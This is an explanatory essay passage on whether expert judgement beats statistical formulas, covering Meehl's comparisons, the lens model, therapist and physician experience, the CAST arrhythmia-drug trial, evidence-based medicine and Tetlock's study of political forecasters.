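Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia found a much wider gap. She rated 343 patients on 30 items from their histories and psychiatric examinations, then added up the ratings using weights chosen in advance. Her scale predicted the correct outcome category, out of five, for about 81% of the patients, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The staff also judged how well the treatment had worked, which probably made their predictions look more accurate than they were.

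Meehl found about 20 such comparisons for his 1954 book. He scored one for the clinicians, but its statistics contained an error and it should have counted as a draw. In all the others, the formula did at least as well.

### What 136 studies found

The book alarmed clinicians and prompted many more comparisons. Grove and four colleagues combined 136 of them in a meta-analysis, published in full in 2000 and summarised by Grove and Meehl. The studies covered medical and psychiatric diagnosis, success in jobs and training, violence, bankruptcy and much else. One side counted as clearly better if its lead was at least as large as the difference between getting 50% and 60% of predictions right. Formulas did clearly better in 64 studies and clinicians in 8, while the two were roughly level in the other 64. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

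Formulas therefore did not win a majority of the studies, but a draw is still a poor result for the clinicians. In most of the studies they had all the information used in the formula and more, often including an interview, yet neither the extra information nor their experience gave them an advantage. The eight studies that clinicians won had no obvious feature in common, so they don't show that clinicians are better at a particular kind of prediction. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) notes that a 2006 review of predictions in counselling by Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

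A formula can predict better than a professional and still predict badly. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania, where interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects and the parole board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. Researchers measured accuracy as a correlation, which is 0 when predictions have no linear relation to what happens and 1 when they track it perfectly. None of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with failure. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is still far too weak to predict with confidence what any one prisoner will do. The comparison may be a little unfair to the interviewers because, as with bail decisions, nobody could check their predictions for the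 15% of prisoners whom the board kept in prison.

### Why a copy of the clinician can beat the clinician

Psychologists use the lens model to explain these results. They picture a judge who cannot see the outcome directly and looks at it through a set of cues, such as test scores or past convictions. A researcher then fits two formulas, each a weighted sum of the same cues. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts what the clinician will say. Kaufmann and Wittmann give the equation that connects them:

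accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Accuracy is the correlation between the clinician's judgements and the outcomes. The other terms are correlations too:

- Re is how closely the first formula follows the outcome, so it measures how predictable the outcome is from these cues.
- Rs is how closely the second formula follows the clinician's judgements, so it measures how consistently the clinician applies one set of weights.
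- G is how well the two formulas' predictions agree, so it measures how close the clinician's weights are to the right ones.
- C is how far the clinician's departures from the second formula match the outcome's departures from the first. It is positive if the clinician recognises something real that a weighted sum of the cues misses.

Suppose C is zero, so the last part of the equation drops out. A clinician with G = 0.9, Re = 0.6 and Rs = 0.7 has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. This clinician knows nearly the right weights but applies them unevenly, and might rate the same file more pessimistically late on a Friday or after a patient with a similar history has relapsed. If the clinician were perfectly consistent, Rs would be 1 and accuracy would rise to 0.54. With the right weights as well, it would reach 0.60, the most any weighted sum of these cues can achieve. Inconsistency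 therefore accounts for 0.16 of the 0.22 gap between this clinician and the best formula, and mistaken weights account for the other 0.06.

The formula that predicts the clinician's judgements applies the clinician's weights with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is G × Re, or 0.54 in this example. This explains a result that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published in 1970. Clinicians had used personality test scores to judge whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, and Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. The models were generally more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, although Goldberg had fitted them to the clinicians' judgements and not to the correct diagnoses.

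In practice the gain is usually smaller than in the example. Kaufmann and Wittmann list 39 results from medicine, business, education and psychology. The model of the judge was more accurate in 28, the judge was more accurate in 10, and one was a tie. The median gain in correlation was 0.04. One reason may be that some of what the model leaves out is not error. In the example, the clinician would do better than the model if C were above about 0.28. Dawes and colleagues say researchers have consistently found that what the model leaves out is unrelated to accuracy, but the ten results where the judge was more accurate suggest that it sometimes contains real knowledge.

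That knowledge need not come from experience. Some of the largest exceptions come from a study in which people estimated patients' IQs from their responses to inkblots. Ten clinicians of varying experience did better than their models by 0.14 and 0.17 in the two listed results, but five students did better than theirs by 0.19. These figures are uncertain because the study had so few judges and only 30 patients. Across all their studies, Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the gain from using a model depended on whether the judge was an expert or a novice.

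The equation also implies a limit on what practice can achieve. Practice cannot raise Re, which depends on the world and the available cues, unless the clinician discovers better cues. It can improve the weights the clinician gives to the cues, but raising G from 0.8 to 0.9 in the example would raise accuracy only from 0.34 to 0.38.

### Broken legs

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows him has just heard that he broke his leg. That person should ignore the formula. It would not include broken legs, because they are too rare for past data to show their effect on cinema visits. Clinicians can argue that many patients have something equivalent to a broken leg, and that experience helps them notice it.

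A 90% prediction has odds of 9 to 1, so a new fact can bring the probability below 50% only if its likelihood ratio is above nine. This means the fact must be more than nine times as probable when the professor stays at home as when he goes out. A leg in plaster easily meets that standard, but an impression that he seemed tired this morning does not.

Clinicians who overrule a formula too often lose accuracy. Suppose a formula is right about 70 patients in 100 on a yes-or-no question, and a clinician reverses its answer for 20 of them. If the formula is as accurate for those 20 as for the rest, it was right about 14 and wrong about 6, so the clinician's total falls from 70 to 62. If the clinician instead reverses only two answers, both because of a fact that the formula leaves out and that makes its answer wrong, the total rises to 72. Reversing answers improves accuracy only in cases where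 the formula is wrong more than half the time.

In the few experiments that Dawes and colleagues cite, people who were given a rule overrode it too often. In one from 1986, people tried to pick the winners of an annual baseball award. The researchers correctly told them that the candidate whose team had finished higher won 70% of the time. Following that rule every time would have given 14 right answers, but people averaged fewer. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. In an earlier experiment, experts given a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis also diagnosed less accurately than the rule alone would have.

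Dawes also tested whether experienced judges would pick out the exceptional cases they fear a formula would miss. He worked on graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon, and had found that a cut-off on grades and test scores would remove 55% of the applicants the committee rejected and none that it accepted. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he also passed on anyone below it who seemed to have some special strength. None of his colleagues noticed, and none of those applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission, because others above the cut-off had comparable strengths. This shows that the cut-off agreed with the committee, but not that the committee was right about who would make a good psychologist.

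### What experienced observers contribute

Someone still has to choose the cues for a formula and, often, observe them. Experts decided which of Burgess's factors were favourable, and Wittman's scale included judgements that only someone with psychiatric training could make. Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal, tested experts' observations separately from their predictions. Three pathologists examined 193 biopsy slides, rated each on nine features that they considered important, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the nine separate ratings did predict survival modestly.

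So the pathologists had seen useful information in the slides but could not combine it into a good forecast. Someone listening to an experienced clinician could likewise separate the clinician's observations from their forecasts. An observation such as "He has stopped taking his tablets" may be strong evidence even if the clinician's overall forecast for the patient is not.

Doctors who examine the patient themselves have done better against formulas. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis. Each study compared doctors' judgement with a statistical scoring rule on the same patients. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the doctors and the rule missed a similar proportion of cases among the patients they cleared, although in 9 of these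 the rule cleared more patients and so gave fewer false alarms. The rule missed more cases in 8 comparisons, and gave fewer false alarms in only 2 of those. In the remaining 2 comparisons, the rule missed fewer cases but gave more false alarms.

Many of these differences came from where the doctors and the rules set the cutoff between sick and well. One study covered 8,138 emergency patients, of whom 561 had a blood clot in the lung. If doctors had cleared everyone they thought had less than a 15% chance of a clot, they would have cleared 67% of the patients and missed about 160 clots. A rule that cleared only patients with none of its warning signs would have missed about 25 clots, but it would have cleared only 24% of the patients and sent thousands without clots for further tests. Which is better is a value judgment about how harmful a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan.

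Sanders and colleagues had concerns about bias in most of the studies. In many, the researchers who applied the rule may already have known the diagnosis. That would favour the rules, which makes the doctors' results more impressive. The review supports trusting doctors' judgement, but it doesn't show that years of practice improved it, because half of the studies did not report how experienced the doctors were.

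Dawes and colleagues had already noticed that some of the exceptions to the usual pattern came from medicine, where the doctors had often examined the patient and the formula had less to work with. A formula that included what the doctors saw might have done as well or better. In one of their examples, a critical care doctor predicted outcomes better than a scoring system for severely ill patients, but a later version of that system was better than such judgement at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. Where no such formula exists, the doctor's judgement may still be the best guide available.

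### Whether years of practice help

A patient choosing between two clinicians needs to know whether the one with more experience is likely to be better, rather than how clinicians compare with formulas. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies comparing the accuracy of 4,607 clinicians with different amounts of training or practice. The more experienced clinicians were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. Spengler and colleagues describe this as a gain of almost 13%, which is about the difference between getting 47% and 53% of judgements right. Researchers later examined studies from 1997 to 2010, covering 6,685 clinicians, and found nearly the same effect, 0.16 standard deviations.

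An effect of 0.12 is of little use for choosing between two clinicians. If accuracy follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen experienced clinician will be more accurate than a randomly chosen inexperienced one about 53% of the time. The 0.12 also combines the effects of education and practice, so the effect of practice alone could be smaller or larger.

Clinicians also treat people, and experience might help more with treatment than with prediction. *On the relationship between therapist experience and psychotherapy outcome*, an older review, reports that Smith and Glass compared 475 studies in 1977 and found a correlation of zero between therapists' years of experience and their patients' results. But only about 30% of those therapists had five or more years of training and practice, and the research compared different therapists, who may have differed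 in many other ways.

*Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) avoided the second problem by following the same therapists over time. It used records of 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at the counselling centre of a large American university. Patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily functioning before every session. The centre assigned patients to therapists mainly by who had a free slot, so experienced therapists were unlikely to be getting harder cases.

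Patients improved by 0.94 standard deviations on average, about as much as in clinical trials. But the improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations with each year a therapist had been at the centre, which is about one fewer success per 148 patients each year. The decline remained when Goldberg and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, how long treatment lasted, and the therapist's caseload and age. The decline is too small to matter to a patient, but it is evidence against any large average gain from experience.

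Of the 170 therapists, 67 had results that improved over time. Chance alone would make some records improve, so this doesn't show that all 67 learned from experience. The differences between therapists' trends were larger than chance would explain, but still very small. The median therapist had only two and a half years of records, so the study covers short stretches of a career better than whole careers. However, the results were similar for therapists who started with more experience.

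Goldberg and colleagues contrast their findings with a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom felt they had developed over their careers. Those with at least 15 years in practice were more likely to feel effective than those with less experience. Seeing most patients improve may encourage this feeling, but it is little evidence that current patients improve more than those the therapist treated in the first year of practice.

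Therapists did improve with experience in one respect. The odds that a patient would leave after only one or two sessions fell by about 2% for each year the therapist had worked at the centre. Therapists may find it easier to learn how to keep patients because it is hard to miss when one doesn't come back. They could also see their patients' questionnaire scores, but they couldn't learn from those scores what another approach would have achieved. Some of the same researchers also followed therapists who had a clearer system of feedback, and the results suggested that therapists can improve with experience.

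Later research has mostly found that experience makes therapists neither better nor worse. Germer and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 and largely found no association between experience and results, according to *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (2024) describes 29 therapists whom researchers scored in role-plays with a standard patient. Those with more years of experience with this therapy scored somewhat lower, though the difference could be due to chance, and their experience had no significant effect on how much their real patients improved. With so few therapists and patients, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

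*A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, from 4,589 people with symptoms of depression in three trials. Participants worked through an online course while a therapist sent them written feedback. The number of people a therapist had already guided was unrelated to how much participants improved or whether they finished the course. But the course was the same for everyone, and less than 1% of the variation in improvement came from differences between therapists, so experience could explain little of it. Many studies of face-to-face therapists, who choose their own methods, have found larger differences, up to 15% of the variation. A patient may therefore benefit from finding a better therapist, but years in practice are a poor way to recognise one.

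## Physicians' experience and clinical trials

Physicians, like therapists, choose treatments as well as make predictions, and a formula that predicts which patients will die does not show which drug would save them. For choosing treatments, the main alternative to experience is the randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random who gets a treatment and then compare the groups. In the late 1980s, researchers ran such a trial of a treatment that many heart specialists trusted and found that it was killing patients.

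### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

Many heart attack survivors have extra beats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, report that increases in these beats are associated with a fourfold higher death rate. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very effectively. Regulators had approved both for serious arrhythmias (heart rhythm disturbances), but most doctors also thought it worth suppressing extra beats that caused few or no symptoms, because they expected this to prevent deaths. No earlier trial had shown that it did. In *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the cardiologist Maloney (1989) cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by 1989.

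Doctors could see the drugs working, because heartbeat recordings showed fewer extra beats. Some had also seen what looked like evidence that the drugs prolonged life. In Sensible Medicine's *Most Important*, the physician David Rind recalls that specialists at his hospital treated patients with more dangerous arrhythmias by trying one drug after another, looking for one that suppressed the arrhythmia. Patients whose arrhythmia was suppressed lived much longer than those for whom no drug worked. Rind, then a trainee, asked how the specialists knew they weren't just picking out people who would have lived longer anyway.

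His suspicion was reasonable, since a heart that responds easily to a drug may be healthier. Later data on heart attack survivors were consistent with it. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer deaths from arrhythmia than patients whose extra beats were hard to suppress, even though the drugs raised the death rate.

Doctors had also seen the drugs do harm. In *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats*, a survey of 65 American university cardiologists, 98% had patients whose arrhythmia had worsened on drugs of this general kind. But when someone with a damaged heart dies suddenly, a doctor usually can't tell whether the drug or the disease was responsible. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that earlier drug company data on more than 3,000 patients had given no sign of the danger either.

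### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling heart attack survivors in June 1987. Every patient first tried one or more of three drugs: encainide, flecainide and the newer moricizine. Patients could enter the main trial only if a drug removed at least 80% of their extra heartbeats. Researchers then randomly assigned them either the drug that had worked for them or an identical-looking placebo. Both groups therefore contained only people who had responded to a drug, which dealt with the problem Rind had noticed.

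CAST's designers planned a one-tailed test, which looks only for benefit. Proving harm was not their main aim, and they thought a monitoring board would be unlikely to let a trial run long enough to prove it. The independent monitoring board asked for stronger proof of benefit and added a warning threshold for harm. In September 1988 the board saw a first count of sudden deaths, 3 among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The groups were identified by code letters, so the members did not know which was taking the drugs, and they decided the numbers were too small to act on. Late reports from the clinics raised the counts to 10 and 22.

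By April 1989 the results had crossed the threshold for harm, and the board stopped the two older drugs. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the deaths after an average of ten months:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 730 | 56 | 7.7% |
| Placebo | 725 | 22 | 3.0% |

The death rate on the drugs was 2.5 times as high as on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The final count, which included late reports and people revived from cardiac arrest, was 63 of 755 on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo. Researchers went on testing moricizine alone until July 1991, when the board stopped that trial too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with 3 on placebo.

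A cardiologist in practice would have had little chance of noticing this. If forty such patients took the drug for ten months, about three would die at CAST's rates, compared with about one without it. The cardiologist would see three deaths among people who had all had heart attacks, and 37 survivors with calmer heart tracings. Someone who believed that 10% of untreated patients die would expect four deaths and count three as a small success. Older research encouraged such overestimates. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) describes the one-year death rate among CAST's placebo patients, 3.9%, as low compared with earlier studies.

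Cardiologists praised the drugs while the drugs were killing patients, and would also have praised them if the drugs had saved lives. Their praise therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about survival.

Strong expectations can also lead researchers to dismiss a trial's results. In an essay for the James Lind Library, a website on the history of medical research, the cardiologist John Hampton describes a small trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, that he and his colleagues ran in 1980. Nine of the 48 patients on the drug died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. If the drug had no effect on deaths, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1.5% of the time. But the team attributed the difference to chance, because they had set out to study heart rhythm and the overall death rate was about what they expected. Journals rejected the paper, and it did not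 appear until 1993. Hampton now thinks the drug probably caused the extra deaths, and believes that combining the earlier trials of such drugs could have helped prevent tens of thousands of deaths.

### How often trials overturn established practice

Studies have contradicted many established medical practices besides the one tested in CAST. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the New England Journal of Medicine from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 articles that tested a practice doctors already used. The results contradicted the practice in 146 articles (40%), supported it in 138 (38%), and were inconclusive in the other 79.

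The survey does not show that 40% of what doctors do is useless or harmful. Researchers mostly test practices that somebody doubts, and nobody is likely to run a trial of setting broken legs. A leading journal may also prefer surprising results, and a single study can be wrong. The survey is more informative about disputed practices, where experienced doctors use a treatment and other people doubt it enough to pay for a study. Among the 284 articles with a clear answer, the doubters were right about half the time. If disputes that get studied are typical, a listener should not assume that the experienced side is usually right.

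### Evidence-based medicine

A group of doctors, Guyatt, Cairns and colleagues (1992), gave the name "evidence-based medicine" to the view that medicine should rely less on experience of this kind. *Evidence-Based Medicine* argued that intuition, unsystematic clinical experience and reasoning about how disease works were not sufficient grounds for treating patients, and that doctors should learn to find and judge clinical research for themselves.

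The article opens with a 43-year-old man who has just had his first seizure and wants to know whether he will have another. In the old way, a junior doctor asks a senior one, who says that the risk is high but cannot give a number. The patient goes home vaguely frightened. In the new way, the junior doctor spends half an hour and $2.68 on a computer search and finds a suitable study. It puts the risk at 43–51% within a year, falling below 20% if he goes 18 months without a seizure. The senior doctor was right that the risk is high, but the patient could do much more with the numbers, for instance when deciding how long to go without driving.

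*Evidence-Based Medicine* also describes clinical experience as a crucial part of becoming a competent doctor, particularly for diagnosis, and accepts that nobody will ever adequately test many aspects of practice. It holds that experienced colleagues can teach methods of taking a history and examining a patient that no formal research could supply. But it rejects the older assumption that unsystematic experience is a valid way to learn whether a treatment works. CAST supports that distinction, since doctors had correctly believed that the drugs suppressed extra beats but were mistaken in thinking this kept people alive.

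The term "evidence-based medicine" spread fast. *History of Medicine* (2013) reports that it appeared in two article titles in 1992, and that more than 1,000 articles had used it by 1997. The founders had less evidence for their own programme than they demanded for a drug. They listed as an assumption that doctors trained in this way would give better care, which would be hard to test in a trial. Critics feared that doctors would just follow recipes. A later statement, *Evidence based medicine: what it is and what it isn't*, replied that the approach could not be "cookbook" medicine because doctors had to combine research with their own expertise and the patient's choice.

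### The defence of clinical experience

In *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, the psychiatrist Luchins (2012) argues that much of what a good doctor knows is tacit, like the neonatal nurses' sense of which babies were ill. He cites experiments in which people learned to recognise strings of letters that followed hidden rules. With enough practice they could write down some of the rules, but newcomers who relied on those rules did worse than the people who had written them. If medicine is similar, a guideline will always leave out part of what its authors know.

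He also argues that a doctor treats one person, while a trial reports an average. A treatment that helps most people may harm a particular patient, and an experienced doctor may notice what makes that patient different. Formulas also only predict outcomes, and doctors need to know what causes those outcomes in order to change them.

One of Luchins's examples suggests that doctors can learn what a formula contains and then work without it. Trainee doctors were sending 90% of patients with a suspected heart attack to a coronary care unit, many of them unnecessarily. Researchers planned to give the trainees a card with a scoring rule based on seven findings. The trainees' decisions improved as soon as they heard about the card, before they had it, and stayed better after the researchers took it away. Luchins concludes that they had learned which signs to look at and no longer needed the arithmetic.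 That is plausible, but they learned those signs from a rule that researchers had tested on past patients' records, and when they had relied on their own experience they had sent nearly everyone to the unit.

Another of his examples undermines his argument. An imaginary tribe wants to know what causes babies, so it randomly assigns 100 women to have intercourse and 100 to abstain. Twenty women in the first group become pregnant, as do five in the second who had falsely reported abstaining. The tribe sees only a modest correlation and abandons the theory. But a fourfold difference between random groups of that size would arise by chance only about once in a thousand trials. The trial was good and the tribe misinterpreted its result, so the example is a reason to learn statistics.

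CAST is a harder case for this defence, because the doctors who prescribed the drugs were reasoning about causes. They knew that extra beats often came before sudden death and that the drugs removed them. They did not know whether removing the beats would prevent the deaths, which could only be learned by comparing deaths with and without the drugs.

CAST also accounted for differences between patients. Each patient tried the drugs first and entered the main trial only if one of them worked on that patient's heartbeat. An experienced doctor would have fitted the treatment to the patient in much the same way, but the drugs still killed more people than they saved.

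The drugs could still have saved some patients, but at most about 3 in 100 over those ten months, because that is how many died on placebo. If the drugs did save all three, they must also have caused all of the 7.7 deaths per 100 among people taking them. A doctor who wanted to treat only the patients who would benefit would have had to pick out at most about three in every hundred. Experience could not teach a doctor to do that, because the doctor would never learn which survivors owed their lives to the drug.

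For some complaints, a doctor can test a treatment on a single patient. Someone with chronic pain can take a drug in some weeks and a placebo in others, in random order and without knowing which is which. This produces good evidence about that person, but only when the condition is stable and the drug's effect wears off quickly. It also cannot test whether a treatment changes the risk of death.

The defence is stronger when the patient differs from the people in the trial. Hampton had once called for doctors to base their practice on controlled trials, but he began to lose faith in the trials because his patients always seemed older than the participants and had several diseases at once. Doctors can also apply a trial's results too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the warning against flecainide after a heart attack but objects that doctors extended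 it to people with other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, without direct evidence. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, from 2025, notes that few CAST patients had undergone the operations now used to restore blood flow to the heart.

A doctor with such a patient has to decide without a trial, and may reasonably use experience because nothing better exists. But the lack of a trial doesn't make the experience more accurate. The doctor still cannot see how the same patient would have fared on another treatment, and neither could cardiologists in the 1980s.

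Experience is more reliable in diagnosis, where a scan, an operation or the next week's symptoms will often show whether the doctor was right. Even there feedback can fail, as it did with the physicians who overestimated the chance of pneumonia. A listener can therefore trust an experienced doctor more on "this looks like appendicitis" than on "this drug will help you live longer".

### What an expert saw and what an expert thinks

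Committees that write treatment guidelines need experienced doctors. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman, in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (2019), propose separating the evidence these experts offer from their opinions. A doctor who says "I gave this drug to 60 patients and nine had serious bleeding" is giving evidence, while "We should stop using this drug" is an opinion, which may rest on those 60 patients, on a trial or on a rumour. Before its members start arguing, the committee can ask them all to report their observations on the same form, and publish the answers. It can then judge how reliable those observations are, as it would with any other evidence.

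Many committees already use a system called GRADE, which rates how certain the evidence is on a four-step scale from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and is rated lower if it has flaws. Observations without random assignment normally start lower. The committee then makes its recommendation as a separate step, in which it also considers costs and what patients value. A confident specialist can still influence the recommendation, but the rating lets readers see when little evidence supports the specialist's view.

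Asking for counts makes it harder to forget failures, but it does not provide a comparison group. Imagine that fifty cardiologists had filled in such forms in 1988, each with forty patients. At CAST's rates, they would have reported about 154 deaths among 2,000 patients, or 7.7%. A committee that compared that rate with the higher death rates in older studies might well have found it reassuring. The form would have been much more useful for questions that doctors can answer by counting, such as how often the drugs caused blurred vision.

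Doctors can make the same separation at the bedside. *Evidence-Based Medicine* recommends that teachers tell students what each decision rests on. In one of its examples, a man has had a heart attack. Studies put his risk of another major event within a year at 4%, and trials suggest that aspirin cuts this risk by a quarter, to 3%, so doctors must treat 100 such patients to prevent one event. In the other example, a woman has pneumonia. Nobody has systematically studied how long to give antibiotics, so the teacher admits that ten days is arbitrary and a somewhat shorter or longer course would be equally reasonable. The teacher may have treated hundreds of patients with each condition, but a student has much better reason to follow the advice about aspirin.

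### Whether doctors with more years give better care

A patient may care less about whether doctors in general are right than about whether to see the older one or the younger one. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 59 articles containing 62 separate evaluations of how performance varied with a doctor's age or years in practice. In 32 of the 62, performance declined with experience on every measure. A review of later research, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), covered 63 evaluations and reached a very different result:

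| Relation between experience and quality | Research from 1966 to mid-2004 | Research from mid-2004 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Better on some or all measures | 2 (3%) | 27 (43%) |
| No association | 13 (21%) | 22 (35%) |
| Worse on some or all measures | 45 (73%) | 14 (22%) |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 (3%) | not listed separately |

The later review found no clear link between experience and quality overall, but it did find that more experienced doctors gave safer care, particularly in surgery.

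Part of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. Choudhry and colleagues found 12 studies of knowledge, and in all of them the longer-serving doctors knew less. Another 43 studies examined whether doctors followed current standards, and 30 of those found at least some decline with experience. Such measures favour recent graduates, because doctors who graduated thirty years ago have had to unlearn things that new graduates were never taught. In one of the knowledge studies, 1,211 physicians answered questions about treatments for heart attacks. Those under 40 were more likely to believe in drugs that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in giving lidocaine to prevent arrhythmias. Trials had discredited that use of lidocaine, which rested on the same reasoning as the drugs in CAST.

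Following a guideline is a sign of good care only if the guideline is right. In 1988, an inspector who rated doctors on how thoroughly they suppressed extra heartbeats would have given the highest ratings to those whose patients were most likely to die. Luchins similarly complains that a list of the 405 American hospitals that followed clinical protocols most closely included none of the 17 on a well-known honour roll of the best hospitals. But the honour roll may be wrong, so the mismatch does not show which list is the better guide.

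Deaths and other results for patients are a fairer test, but only seven studies in the older review measured them. Four found worse results of some kind among longer-serving doctors, and the other three found no difference. The strongest study followed 39,007 patients hospitalized with heart attacks. Their death rate was 0.5% higher for each year since the doctor had graduated, though the standard error was 0.27%, so the true figure could be close to zero. Another study covered 275 heart bypass surgeons and found higher death rates among the patients of those with more years in practice. That conflicts with the later finding on surgery, and neither review establishes why.

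Generation may explain some of the gap between older and younger doctors. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that older doctors in their studies had trained before evidence-based medicine and might have been less willing to accept it. If so, the gap should shrink as younger doctors age, which fits the better results after 2004. The change could also come from different measures or specialties in the later studies. Researchers would have to follow the same doctors for decades to separate the effects of age and generation, and medicine would change in the meantime.

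Years are also a poor measure of practice. A surgeon who has done an operation ten times a year for 25 years has done it 250 times, while one who has done it 80 times a year for six years has done it 480 times. In *Surgeon Volume and Operative Mortality in the United States* (2003), Birkmeyer and colleagues studied eight operations in about 474,000 older patients and found that, for all eight, patients were more likely to die if their surgeon did the operation rarely. Practice may improve surgeons, but good surgeons may also attract more patients, and the study cannot separate these effects. Some researchers adjust for the number of patients each doctor treats when they compare older and younger doctors. This can hide a benefit of experience if doctors improve by treating more patients.

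*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa et al., 2017) suggests that current practice matters in other fields too. The study compared doctors working in the same hospitals, where work schedules largely determined which doctor treated each patient. Among patients whose doctor was under 40, 10.8% died within 30 days of admission, compared with 12.1% of those whose doctor was 60 or older. But age made no difference among doctors who treated many patients. This may be because treating many patients keeps older doctors up to date, or because older doctors who are struggling cut their hours.

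Newer research on knowledge is mostly consistent with the older review. *Knowledge of Medical Education on Maternal and Child Primary-Care Among Physicians*, from 2024, found that doctors who were under 35 or had worked in their clinics for less than ten years scored better on the care of mothers and children. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, from 2019, found that older physicians were worse at judging whether an abstract exaggerated its results. Doctors who had led research were better at spotting exaggeration but were also too critical of accurate abstracts.

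These tests leave out much of what patients hope to get from an older doctor. Choudhry and colleagues acknowledge that long-serving physicians may be better at diagnosis or at handling complicated cases, and that nobody had rigorously assessed either. Some studies, but not all, found that their patients were more satisfied. For a routine prescription, a patient has little reason to prefer the doctor with more years in practice. Before surgery, it makes more sense to ask how often the surgeon performs the operation now and how those patients have fared.

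## Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Political experts rarely state probabilities, and almost nobody writes down what they predicted. A patient can ask how a surgeon's past operations turned out, but someone listening to a specialist on Russia or inflation usually has no similar record to ask for. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began recording and scoring experts' predictions in the mid-1980s and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. He did not find that experts know nothing, though some readers have taken the book as proof of that.

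### Tetlock's study of 284 experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work involved forecasting political or economic events. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes them as economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Collins's book review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field. Tetlock promised them anonymity, and they made about 28,000 predictions over nearly twenty years.

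A typical question had three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it. Economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the outcomes, so seven points meant a 70% probability. Once the outcomes were known, Tetlock scored each person on calibration and on discrimination between outcomes.

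Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts, which gives each of the three outcomes the same probability. The experts did slightly better than the chimpanzee, slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same, and much worse than statistical models built from past data. They were also overconfident. He told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's radio show, that when the experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. Larrick and Feiler give the same figure for people in general.

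### Why "no better than chimps" is wrong

The Journal of Accountancy said the experts' forecasts were no more likely to be accurate than those of dart-throwing monkeys. Michael Gove, who campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, cited the book as a reason to doubt the many experts who disagreed with him. Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading" in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*.

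An expert can score no better than chance and still know a good deal. Suppose an expert always gives 80% to one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the others. If we average the squared errors over the three outcomes (so lower is better), the chimpanzee scores 0.22 on every question. The expert scores 0.02 when the favoured outcome happens and 0.49 when it does not. An expert who is right 57% of the time therefore only ties with the chimpanzee, even though random darts would be right only 33% of the time. A listener could ignore the 80% and still learn something useful from which outcome the expert favoured.

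Tetlock also tested psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, whose forecasts were far less accurate than the experts' and less accurate than chance. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2007), thinks Tetlock should have stressed this result much more, because it is the book's only major comparison between experts and laypeople. The result counts against using the book to dismiss experts in favour of ordinary common sense.

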